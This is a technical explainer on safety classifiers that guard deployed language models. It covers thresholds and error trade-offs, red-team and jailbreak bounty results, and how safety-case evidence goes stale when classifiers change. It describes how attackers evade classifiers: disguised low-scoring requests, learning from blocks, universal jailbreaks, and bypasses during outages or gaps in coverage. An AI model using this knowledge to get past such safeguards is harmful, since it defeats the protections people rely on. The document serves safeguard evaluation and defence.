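# Changes to deployed safety classifiers and the validity of earlier safeguard assessments

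## How safety classifiers protect a deployed model and what a test of them shows

A safety classifier is a model that screens requests to a larger AI model or its answers and decides which to block. It can be a separate language model or a small probe on the larger model's internal activity. Companies that sell access to large language models put safety classifiers around their most capable ones, mainly to keep people from getting detailed help with things like biological weapons or cyberattacks. They test the protected system and cite the results as evidence that it is safe enough to offer. Some present the results in a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low, with evidence for each claim.

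Developers retrain, adjust or replace safety classifiers, often without changing the main model. After each change, the system in use is no longer exactly the one that the testers attacked. How far the old results still apply depends on how the system's parts work together and on what each test measured.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user sends a question about laboratory methods to a protected chat system. In the simplest arrangement, an input classifier checks the question first. If it flags the question, the system stops before the main model produces anything. Otherwise the question goes to the main model, which may still decline because its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. If the main model starts to answer, an output classifier scores the text as the model generates it and can cut the answer off partway.

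A refusal by the model and a block by a classifier can look much alike from the outside. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for programmers who build on its Claude models, explains that a classifier block returns its own stop code, while the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. A tester who counts all refusals together cannot tell how much of the protection comes from the classifiers, and so how much of it a new classifier might change.

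Some systems send a blocked request to a less capable model, called a fallback, instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier on the newer Claude models can stop a request before any output or partway through, and the response names a policy area such as biology or cybersecurity. The programmer can then have the system retry the request on the model that Anthropic recommends for that area, or name up to three other models. Some areas have no recommended fallback, and the refusal stands in those cases. If a streamed answer breaks off, the fallback model continues from the partial text. Later turns of the same conversation can then go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Two customers with the same main model and classifiers can therefore have different systems, because one gets a refusal where the other gets a weaker model's answer. That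 answer is only as safe as the weaker model and its own safeguards.

Other developers combine the layers differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers that run on the internal activity of the two larger models in the family, real-time scanning of certain conversations, and automated searches for unsafe patterns across many conversations.

Application developers who don't have their own safety classifier can use someone else's. Guard models are language models trained as safety classifiers, and many makers publish them for others to run. A moderation endpoint is a safety classifier that a provider offers as an online service, and the provider can change the model behind it. OpenAI's endpoint returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, along with a yes-or-no flag, and the application decides how to use them.

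### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most classifiers produce a score, and the system blocks items that score above a threshold. At any threshold, the classifier blocks some harmless items and misses some harmful ones. The counts below are for an invented test on 200 harmful and 10,000 harmless items.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 180 | 20 | 200 |
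| Harmless items | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier lets through, here 20 out of 200, or 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks, here 50 out of 10,000, or 0.5%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) gives the same quantities as conditional probabilities. If y is 1 for a malicious request and 0 for a harmless one, and f(x) = 0 means that the classifier passes request x, the miss rate is Pr(f(x) = 0 | y = 1) and the false-positive rate is 1 − Pr(f(x) = 0 | y = 0).

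Neither rate depends on how common harmful requests are, but the share of blocks that fall on legitimate users does. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful. The classifier in the table would block 90 of them and about 5,000 harmless requests, so 98% of its blocks would fall on legitimate users. This is why developers work to reduce false-positive rates to fractions of a percent. Because nearly all live traffic is harmless, the share of it that a classifier blocks is roughly its false-positive rate.

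Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an openly published guard model, treats this trade-off as the central problem of practical design, since a classifier that relies on keywords will catch many unsafe prompts but also annoy many users with harmless requests. Some developers err on the side of blocking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for deliberately blocking requests that are probably benign.

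### The main designs

The oldest design in use at Anthropic has separate classifiers for input and output. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built both by fine-tuning language models. The output classifier runs while the answer is streaming, so at every token (a word or piece of a word) it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The training loss sums the error of that estimate at every position, measured against the label of the whole answer, and adds a term for next-token prediction. Text a user has already seen cannot be taken back, so the deployed system stops the answer the first time a score crosses the threshold. For the same reason, training gradually shifts from the score at each position to the highest score so far.

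When the input and output classifiers are separate, the output classifier can miss harmful answers that look harmless without the question. Sharma and colleagues tried to address this by training the input classifier to catch requests that would produce such answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later system from the same company, replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone and then scores the answer, batch by batch, together with the prompt. This used about 50% more computation than the pair because a larger model now had to read the output.

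To save computation, a two-stage system screens every exchange with a small classifier and escalates suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, so the first stage can be set to tolerate many of them. In one version, it escalated about 10% of traffic. A miss at the first stage is final, however, because the stronger classifier never receives the exchange. If the first stage escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second blocks 95% of those it receives, the system stops only about 90% (0.95 × 0.95). A test of the second stage alone would measure 95%, because it would leave out the harmful exchanges that the first stage failed to escalate.

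Probes need even less computation. While the main model generates text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In training, they averaged the probe's raw score over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not trigger a block. The probe's scores matched an external classifier's less closely than two external classifiers' scores matched each other, which would explain why combining a probe with an external classifier worked better than using either alone.

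Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a production design in which a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to an external classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the external classifier's. The paper reports that this adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run one of Anthropic's larger models. But the probe reads the activations of one particular model, and the two weights suit one particular pair of scores, so a developer who replaces one part can't assume that the rest will behave as before.

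### From a constitution to training data

A classifier's constitution is a list, in ordinary language, of the kinds of content the classifier should allow and the kinds it should block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. The allowed kinds matter as much as the blocked ones, because without them the classifier tends to block everything on a sensitive subject.

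To turn this list into training examples, Sharma and colleagues had a model without refusal training write requests covering every category of the constitution, and then answers to those requests. Another model removed accidental refusals. The researchers then made more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and rewriting them in the style of known attacks. They also had a model invent further attacks, and added harmless requests to limit false positives. When a new threat appears, they can change the constitution and run the process again without collecting data by hand.

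This convenience is a large part of why classifiers change so often. But a retrained classifier can differ a good deal in strength from its predecessor, even when both are trained from the same constitution. In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, classifiers generally caught more attacks when they were larger and were trained on more data and more kinds of rewriting.

### Component tests and system-level evidence

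A component test runs one classifier on a fixed, labelled dataset. It usually measures recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier catches. The test takes few resources, and developers can repeat it exactly on every new version, but the result applies only to the dataset used. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a paper on safety controls for AI agents, reports a test of Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 on two datasets. The model caught 85% of a curated set of violations, with a false-positive rate of 9%. On a benchmark of malicious instructions aimed at AI agents, a kind of harm that its categories only partly covered, it caught 54%, with a false-positive rate of 10%.

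A fixed dataset also doesn't adapt to the safeguards, as an attacker can. In red-teaming, people or programs try to get past the safeguards and adapt as they learn what works. When they attack the model and all its safeguards together, the results are system-level safeguard evidence. Developers report this evidence as hours of red-teaming, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtain harmful help), or the time attackers needed to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is a way past the safeguards, and a universal one works for most harmful requests in a domain.

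Universal jailbreaks get special attention because a dangerous project takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. They acknowledge that real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker would get most or all of the answers.

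Attacking the whole system can also reveal faults that a test of the classifier alone would miss. During the red-teaming by Sharma and colleagues, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the content correctly, but an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag.

Developers do not always make clear whether they tested the model alone or the full system. The jailbreak evaluation in the GPT-5.6 system card tests the model without its production safeguards, and OpenAI describes it as a measure of one layer. The card also reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks. A new classifier would not change the first result, but it could change the outcome of a search against the full system.

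### The tests of early 2025

The original Constitutional Classifiers work shows clearly that test results apply to particular systems, though as a defence it is now mostly of historical interest. Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 took an active part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

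Anthropic then trained new classifiers to guard a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These were built from a smaller model and used a different constitution, which covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic chose the thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most attacks within set limits on false positives. One limit allowed false positives to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on a public collection of multi-turn conversations. This time the tests were automated. Anthropic reports that the success rate of about 10,000 synthetic attacks fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, an increase of about 19 conversations that was not statistically significant. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

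No single system had both withstood thousands of hours of attack and refused almost no users. The paper's abstract attributes the first result to "early" classifiers and the second to "enhanced" ones, but a hurried reader could easily miss the distinction. To try to connect the two results, Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of the old red-team prompts against classifiers built with the new method, which did better than the prototype. They warned that this test may not be fully representative, since the red-teamers had never targeted the new classifiers.

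An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows which attacks were used and how the answers were graded. Without any classifiers, a model with ordinary refusal training complied with only about 14% of the red-team prompts, compared with 86% of the synthetic attacks. This is probably because the red-teamers had often changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers, so the answers contained less of the harmful detail. The two tests also used different grading rules.

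In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of the model for a week, again with questions about chemical weapons, and deliberately kept the classifiers unchanged throughout. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The earlier programme's result clearly did not hold in this test, though weaker classifiers don't explain the whole difference, because the public also had an automatic grader that showed them at once whether an attack had worked.

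Each of these results applies to the configuration that was tested, meaning the exact main model, classifier versions, thresholds, routing and fallback. Cunningham and colleagues red-teamed four successive configurations and reported a result for each. A deployed configuration can change within weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and announced a newly trained classifier for it on June 30, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a further revision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes stronger cybersecurity safeguards with each launch since February 2026. If an application uses a moderation endpoint, its configuration can change without any action by its developer. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its endpoint and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration.

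## Working out which evidence a classifier change affects

After changing a classifier, a developer can work out which earlier test results depended on the part that changed, and repeat only those tests. This takes less work than repeating every test, which is impractical when red-teaming takes weeks and updates come every few days. It is also safer than assuming that the new version is at least as good as the old one, which is sometimes wrong. Engineers who build reactors, trains and cars take this approach with their safety cases, and much of their method works for AI safeguards too.

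Safety engineers have no standard technique for working out which evidence a change affects. *Safety Case Maintenance*, by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, reviews 65 publications that describe 26 approaches. It finds that standards such as ISO 26262, which covers road vehicles, call for an analysis of each change's impact but don't explain how to do it, and that engineers in industry still do it by hand.

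### Tracing a change

Working out which evidence a change affects requires a record, made before the change, of the configuration behind each result. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) suggests that every item of evidence should carry an input manifest, which lists everything that went into producing the evidence, with version numbers. If the manifest is {(a₁, v₁), …, (aₙ, vₙ)}, the evidence is out of date as soon as any aᵢ has a version later than vᵢ. For a red-team result, the manifest would list every part of the tested configuration, along with the classifiers' constitution. Some evidence depends on a classifier only indirectly. For example, a risk estimate calculated from red-team results may not mention the classifier, so the check also has to cover the manifests of the estimate's inputs.

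Next, the developer describes which component changed, its old and new versions, and what else changed with it. For example, a retrained classifier often needs a new threshold, which is a separate change even if both are released together.

The next step is to trace what the change affects. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, by Kelly and McDermid, gives rules for this, based on a diagram in which evidence supports narrow claims, narrow claims support broader ones, and notes record the context in which each claim holds. If a piece of evidence changes, every claim above it comes into question. A change of context also affects everything beneath the claims that rely on it. The definition of harmful content is part of this context, so if the developer rewrites it, test results can lose their meaning even though the test files are unchanged.

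These rules find the claims that a change might affect, and an engineer then has to decide which ones it does affect. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason for each "no impact" decision, because a mistake there can hide the full consequences of a change. Cârlan and colleagues found that existing methods tend to flag more than a change invalidates. This could make the analysis useless for classifiers, because a developer who retrains often would never have valid red-team evidence if every retraining voided all of it.

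Finally, the developer marks each item of evidence as still valid, valid with a supporting test, or void. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a similar scale for AI systems, with an extra "review" grade for cases where a person must confirm that the evidence holds. The default grade depends on the size of the change and how much the evidence relies on the changed part.

| Reliance on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
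|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing deployment until a set deadline, but not new decisions. Srivastava offers the defaults as illustrations and has not validated them. They fit classifiers poorly in one respect, because a small edit to a classifier can have a large effect. Retraining on a few hundred extra examples can change the score of every request, so it would be safer to count any retraining as at least a minor change, even if it looks like a patch. The scheme also doesn't model how small changes add up, and Srivastava leaves each organisation to set a limit on the total.

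Once the marks are in place, the developer can rerun tests, look for other evidence or weaken the claim. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a nuclear reactor whose control system must respond within 5 seconds. Analysis of the code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in testing is 2.4 seconds. If the analysis tool turns out to be flawed, the test result still supports the claim by a wide margin. A classifier's safety case will likewise stay valid through more updates if it has wide margins and more than one kind of evidence.

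### Seven kinds of change

Changing the threshold does not change the classifier's scores, so the developer can apply the new threshold to stored scores and recalculate the miss and false positive rates without running the classifier again. Lowering the threshold blocks everything the old one blocked and more, so earlier evidence about misses still holds, but claims about false positives need new figures. Raising it puts the red-team results in doubt, because an attack the old threshold stopped may now get through.

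Retraining a classifier on new attacks changes the scores it assigns. The labelled test sets remain usable, but their earlier results no longer hold, so the developer needs to rerun the tests on both harmless and harmful requests. Earlier red-team results need at least a supporting test. If the new training data include the red team's attacks, the classifier's success against those attacks no longer shows how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

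When a developer rewrites the policy or constitution, the test set's labels may also be out of date. A request that used to count as harmless may now count as harmful, so the old and new miss rates measure different things. A rerun is of little use until someone has relabeled the test set and checked that it still represents the requests of concern.

A new architecture, such as a probe in place of a separate classifier, affects all the claims that retraining affects. It can also change how much of an answer the user sees before a block, and whether layers tend to fail on the same attacks. If two layers miss 10% and 20% of attacks and their misses are independent, 2% of attacks get past both. Unless someone has demonstrated independence, Srivastava recommends using the full possible range, here 0 to 10%. A probe reads the main model's activations, so it might fail on the same attacks as the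 model's own refusals, and evidence that the old classifier failed independently would not apply to it.

The classifier's component tests remain valid after a change to the routing or the fallback model, as long as the classifier still receives the same kind of traffic. But the change alters what happens to a blocked request. If the red team counted every block as a success for the defence, its result is no longer valid once blocked requests go to a weaker model that might answer them. The case then needs evidence about that model's capabilities and refusals.

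A provider-side update affects the same claims as retraining, but the application's developer may not know about it. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a thread on a Microsoft support forum, a customer reported that the filter was now passing requests it used to block, although the customer had changed nothing. Support staff supplied filter settings that blocked the requests, and the customer accepted this as a solution. The thread doesn't show whether Microsoft had changed the filter. To check for such changes, a developer can send the same requests to the service every day and compare the scores with earlier ones.

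During an outage, requests may bypass the classifier even though its accuracy hasn't changed. Its component tests all remain valid, but the claim that it screens all traffic is false. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its moderation endpoint, warns that a response can contain an error instead of scores. An application that treats the error as a pass will let the request through. If a classifier misses a share m of the harmful requests it receives, and a share f of all harmful requests bypasses it, the combined miss rate is m + f(1 − m). With a 10% miss rate and a 1% bypass rate, the combined rate is 10.9%. That is only slightly higher than 10%, but an attacker who finds the bypass can avoid the classifier entirely.

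Gaps in coverage can also last much longer than an outage. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Testing only the classifiers could not have revealed this gap.

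### An example safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full safety argument for an imaginary developer. It builds on principles for safeguard evaluation from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The developer protects its assistant with refusal training, input and output classifiers, identity checks and account bans, and pays for reported jailbreaks. Every 24 hours, it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on newly found jailbreaks.

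The top claim, C0, is that the assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a limit, T. C1 is that it could do so only by helping novices along one pathway. C2 is that the risk on this pathway stays below T if the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its procedures. C3 is that the safeguards will remain in place or improve.

Much of C2 rests on red-teaming. Each red-teamer tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number of answers against the time spent getting past the safeguards. Account bans would interrupt this work, so in the main test red-teamers are only told when they would have been banned, and time is added to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the paper, explains that testing all the safeguards at once is often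 impractical, so the developer tests parts separately and combines the results.

An "uplift model" then turns evasion times into risk. In any scenario, the expected yearly harm is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) is the distribution of the time that people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The uplift is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant. Let p₀ be the chance of success with an unprotected assistant and p₁ the chance with a protected one. If a person makes Q requests a day, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes extra time E(r), then

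p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₀(r/Q)

Safeguards delay people but don't otherwise change their progress. Suppose a project needs 90 answers and gets three a day, so it takes 30 days without safeguards. If evasion adds 60 days, the project takes 90 days. A worse classifier that halves the evasion time shortens the project to 60 days. If 10% of people would persist for 90 days and 20% for 60, the harm with the protected assistant doubles. Only E(r) has changed, so the experts' estimates of the other quantities still hold.

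Claim C2.2.1.3, which connects the tests to the deployment, is that the safeguards in the evaluation are a conservative proxy for the deployed ones, meaning that the test does not overstate the protection. The evidence is that the two differ only in the timing of patches. The deployed system gets a patch every 24 hours, while the system in the test also gets one whenever a red-teamer has obtained three answers. Without these extra patches, a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could collect every answer before the next patch, whereas the experts in the example judge that a novice would not benefit from more than three a day. The claim depends heavily on this judgement, because someone who got forty answers on the first day could save them for later, and the test would then overstate the protection.

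The evidence for C3 is the developer's commitment to its procedures, together with a judgement that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. Neither rules out the developer accidentally weakening a classifier.

### When an update makes something worse

Clymer and colleagues accommodate the daily updates in two ways. Where jailbreaks are rare, they suggest testing patching separately. When a red-teamer finds a jailbreak, the developer makes N variations of it and gives them to N red-teamers, which produces a steadier estimate of how well patching works. The red team also keeps attacking the system throughout the deployment. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed T, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

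An update might close a new jailbreak but reopen one that the developer fixed in the spring. The patching test would probably miss this, because it concentrates on variations of the new jailbreak. C2.2.1.3 could then be false, since the red team did most of its work against stronger classifiers, and C3 could be false too. Continuous red-teaming may well find the gap, but the risk estimate could be slow to reflect it. If the developer pools 90 days of results and released the update on day 80, almost nine-tenths of the data come from earlier versions.

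The one-month correction period covers a faulty update fairly well. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to exceed T, partly because novices need a long time to complete an attempt. A faulty update is rarely as bad as having no safeguards, so a developer that needs one month to correct it would have about two months to notice it. However, the safety case has no evidence about how quickly the red team would notice. In C2.1, the claim about corrections, the month starts when the developer identifies the rising risk, although according to a footnote it also includes the time to notice.

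The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak does not attract more attempts. The margin exists only for slow projects. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month is too long if a universal jailbreak could lead to large-scale harm within days, but leave that problem unsolved.

For slow projects, then, the arrangement can probably cope with one bad update that the red team notices. A series of small losses is harder to catch. The developer could strengthen C3 by requiring evidence that each new version is no worse than an earlier one on known attacks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a review of 112 studies, calls this a comparative argument, because it infers safety from a comparison with a baseline. If each daily version is allowed to catch one percentage point fewer attacks than the previous day's, the total loss could reach 30 points in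 a month without a failed test. Using the version that the red team attacked most thoroughly as the baseline for every comparison would prevent this.

### One change traced through the case

Suppose users complain about false positives, and the imaginary developer retrains its output classifier outside the daily cycle. It adds harmless examples and some of the red team's attacks to the training data. It also chooses a new threshold that lowers the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.5%. The constitution and the other safeguards stay the same. Applying the procedure to this change gives the marks below.

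| Evidence | Claim | Mark | Reason or next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests of the assistant without safeguards | C1 | Still valid | No classifier took part in these tests. |
| Procedures for correcting the deployment | C2.1 | Still valid | The developer can still restrict access or bring back the old classifier. |
| Expert review of the set of harmful requests | C2.2.1.2 | Still valid | The pathway and the constitution are the same. |
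| Comparison of tested and deployed safeguards | C2.2.1.3 | Void | They now differ in more than the timing of patches. |
| Skills and pay of the red team | C2.2.1.4 | Still valid | The change does not affect them. |
| Rule against training on red-team attacks except in patching | C2.2.1.4 | Void | This retraining broke the rule, so new tests need attacks that were not in the training data. |
| Time needed to get around a ban | C2.2.2 | Still valid | It depends on the identity checks. The number of bans does depend on the classifier, and the new red-team results will have to include it. |
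| Separate test of patching | C2.2.2 | Valid with a supporting test | Repeat it on the new classifier with a few recent jailbreaks. |
| Expert estimates in the uplift model | C2.2.3 | Still valid | Only E(r) depends on the classifier. |
| Simulation of a complete failure | C2.2.4 | Valid with a supporting test | Rerun it with new evasion times. If people get further before the failure, less than three months may remain. |
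| Red-team evasion times and the resulting risk estimate | C2.3 (current risk is below T) | Void | They describe the old classifier, and the new one may block fewer attacks. |
| Commitment to keep or improve the safeguards | C3 | Valid with a supporting test | Run both versions on the same attacks and compare the results. |

Half of the evidence still applies, but C0 depends on C2.3, so the case does not yet support releasing the new classifier. As a stopgap, the developer could run both versions and block whatever either one flags. The old evidence about misses would then remain valid, but every false positive that users complained about would also remain.

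## Changing a threshold: how far the protection moves

Raising a threshold is the quickest way to respond to complaints about false positives, since the developer only has to change one number. How much protection this removes depends on how well the classifier's scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Deriving the trade-off

Suppose that a classifier gives harmless requests scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and harmful requests scores that follow one with mean d. Both have a standard deviation of 1. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, then at a threshold t

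false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

miss rate = Φ(t − d)

Solving the first equation for t and putting the result into the second gives

miss rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − false-positive rate) − d)

For a fixed d, this is a single curve, and changing the threshold only moves the classifier to a different point on it. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the developer has to increase d, which usually means retraining the classifier.

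The table uses d = 4 for the original classifier and d = 5 for a retrained one. The last column assumes, as in the earlier example, that 100 requests in a million are harmful.

| | Threshold | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Blocks per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 2.33 | 1% | 4.7% | 10,094 |
| Original classifier, higher threshold | 3.09 | 0.1% | 18% | 1,082 |
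| Retrained classifier, higher threshold | 3.09 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 1,097 |

Each further cut in the false positive rate adds more misses than an equal cut before it. At threshold t, a small cut raises the miss rate by e^(dt − d²/2) times the size of the cut. With d = 4, that factor is about 3.7 at t = 2.33 and about 78 at t = 3.09. Reducing false positives tenfold again, to 0.01%, would raise misses from 18% to 39%.

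Blocking falls by 89% whether or not the developer retrains the classifier, but misses nearly quadruple without retraining and fall by two-fifths with it. The two outcomes differ by only 15 blocks in a million, which is less than the 30 or so by which the number of false positives typically varies by chance. A reported fall in blocking, such as the 85% cut in biology-related fallbacks that Anthropic announced for Claude Fable 5 in August 2026, therefore doesn't show whether protection fell.

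Readers need a measure of protection as well as a measure of blocking. For each system they compared, Cunningham and colleagues report both the share of production traffic it refused and the rate at which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities. Their final system was the most robust and refused only 0.05% of traffic. In the normal model, a classifier with d = 4 would miss 24% of harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Keeping misses at 4.7% would require a d of almost 5.

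Real scores can look very different from these curves. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons before it gives a verdict. 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1, which leaves almost no room to adjust the threshold. With false positives limited to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall. Developers should measure error rates on their own data instead of calculating them from a formula.

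Disguised requests tend to score lower than plain ones. If their mean score is 2.5 instead of 4, moving the threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 raises the miss rate from 43% to 72%.

### From a miss rate to the number of attempts

If each attempt gets past the classifier with probability m, independently of the others, the chance that the first success comes on attempt k is (1 − m)^(k−1) × m. The average number of attempts needed is 1/m, which is about 21 at the lower threshold and 5.5 at the higher one. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts rises from 38% at the lower threshold to 86% at the higher one.

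Refusal training adds a second layer of protection. Suppose that the main model declines 80% of the harmful requests that the classifier misses, whatever their score. An attacker then needs an average of 106 attempts at the lower threshold and 28 at the higher one. Both numbers are five times what they would be without refusal training, but raising the threshold still reduces the attempts needed by a factor of almost four.

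The two layers may well fail together, because a disguise that lowers the classifier's score can also make the main model less likely to refuse. In the worst case, the model answers everything the classifier misses, and the averages go back to 21 and 5.5.

Attempts also aren't independent. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a blocked request. If each attacker had a single method that either always worked or never did, 4.7% of them would succeed on the first attempt at the lower threshold and 18% at the higher one. The rest would never succeed, so the average number of attempts would be meaningless.

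Attackers who learn from blocked attempts need fewer than 1/m attempts on average. If they lowered the expected score by 0.1 after each blocked attempt, the average would fall from 21 attempts to about 8 at the lower threshold and from 5.5 to about 4 at the higher one. At the lower threshold, an attacker who found a universal jailbreak on attempt 21 could get ten answers in 30 attempts instead of about 212.

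For these reasons, 1/m is useful mainly as a rough comparison between two thresholds. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues instead uses the time red-teamers actually need to get past the safeguards, which already reflects the effects of correlation and learning.

### Why an untouched threshold can still move

A threshold's effect depends on the scores it is applied to. Suppose that retraining multiplies every score by 0.8 and changes nothing else. The classifier still ranks all requests in the same order, so a test of its ranking would give the same result. But if the threshold stays at 3.09, it now has the effect that a threshold of 3.86 had on the old scores. Misses rise from 18% to 45%, and false positives fall from 0.1% to about 0.006%.

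With a probe, this can happen even if the developer changes neither the probe nor the threshold, because an update to the main model can change the activations that the probe reads. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies this case and defines the operating point as the false-positive rate and the recall at the unchanged threshold. A probe "fails closed" if false positives at least double after the update, and "fails open" if they fall by half or more. Users would soon complain about a probe that fails closed, but a team that relies on complaints would probably miss one that fails open, because it produces fewer complaints than before.

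*When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) measured how much thresholds can differ between models, though for a different task, deciding when an assistant should offer a hint. The threshold that gave a 2% false-alarm rate varied more than threefold across six candidate models. In the worst case, running one model at another's threshold lowered its F1 score by 28 points. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. The models' headline scores did not predict whether using another model's threshold would raise or lower false alarms, or by how much.

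Some developers try to keep scores comparable by calibrating them, so that, for example, about 80% of the items with a score of 0.8 are harmful. One common method divides the raw scores by a constant, called a temperature, before converting them into probabilities. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that this method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.3% to 1.5% for a guard model that gives a verdict without reasoning.

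Calibration helps, but it doesn't determine the miss rate. Even if 80% of the items that score 0.8 are harmful, a large share of all harmful items may score below 0.8, and that share can change with each version.

### Moderation endpoints

OpenAI also calibrates the scores from its moderation endpoint. It promised in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that the scores would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". This does not guarantee that old thresholds will keep working, and OpenAI's guide still includes the warning about recalibration.

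Customers can use "omni-moderation-latest", which lets OpenAI switch them to a newer model, or a dated snapshot from September 2024, which OpenAI says keeps the behaviour consistent. The examples in OpenAI's guide use "omni-moderation-latest", so a programmer who copies them also accepts future upgrades.

A fixed version lasts only until the provider retires it. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. In April 2025 it gave six months' notice for its older moderation models, including one whose name ended in "stable". This rule covers retirements but not upgrades behind the moving name, the changes a customer is least likely to notice.

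OpenAI's published test results are little help in choosing a threshold. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives one figure per category, the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. This figure summarises performance across all thresholds, so a customer can't use it to work out the miss rate or false-positive rate at any one of them.

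Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* has a similar warning about recalibration. Mistral chooses its default thresholds for the best performance on an internal test set, where recall ranges from 0.7 to 1.0 across categories, so the service missed about 30% of violations in the weakest category. Customers can set their own threshold for each category and specify the model version they want.

Mistral's *Changelog* records the release of a new moderation model on March 12, 2026, but doesn't describe how its scores differ from the old model's. Mistral deprecated the old model 19 days later. According to Mistral's notes on the old model, the new version splits "dangerous and criminal content" into two categories and adds one for jailbreaking. A customer can't simply copy the old threshold to both new categories, because a text that scored 0.25 in the combined category might score 0.15 in each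 of the new ones. A threshold of 0.2 would have blocked that text before but would now let it through.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gave some customers a short period to prepare when it upgraded its image and video moderation in 2024. *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* told existing video customers to compare the new labels and confidence scores with their own rules. They could stay on the old version until May 13, or until June 10 if they asked by April 30. AWS moved everyone else automatically. For its language-model filters, AWS lets customers choose a tier to either adopt new capabilities or stay close to their current setup, as described in *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*.

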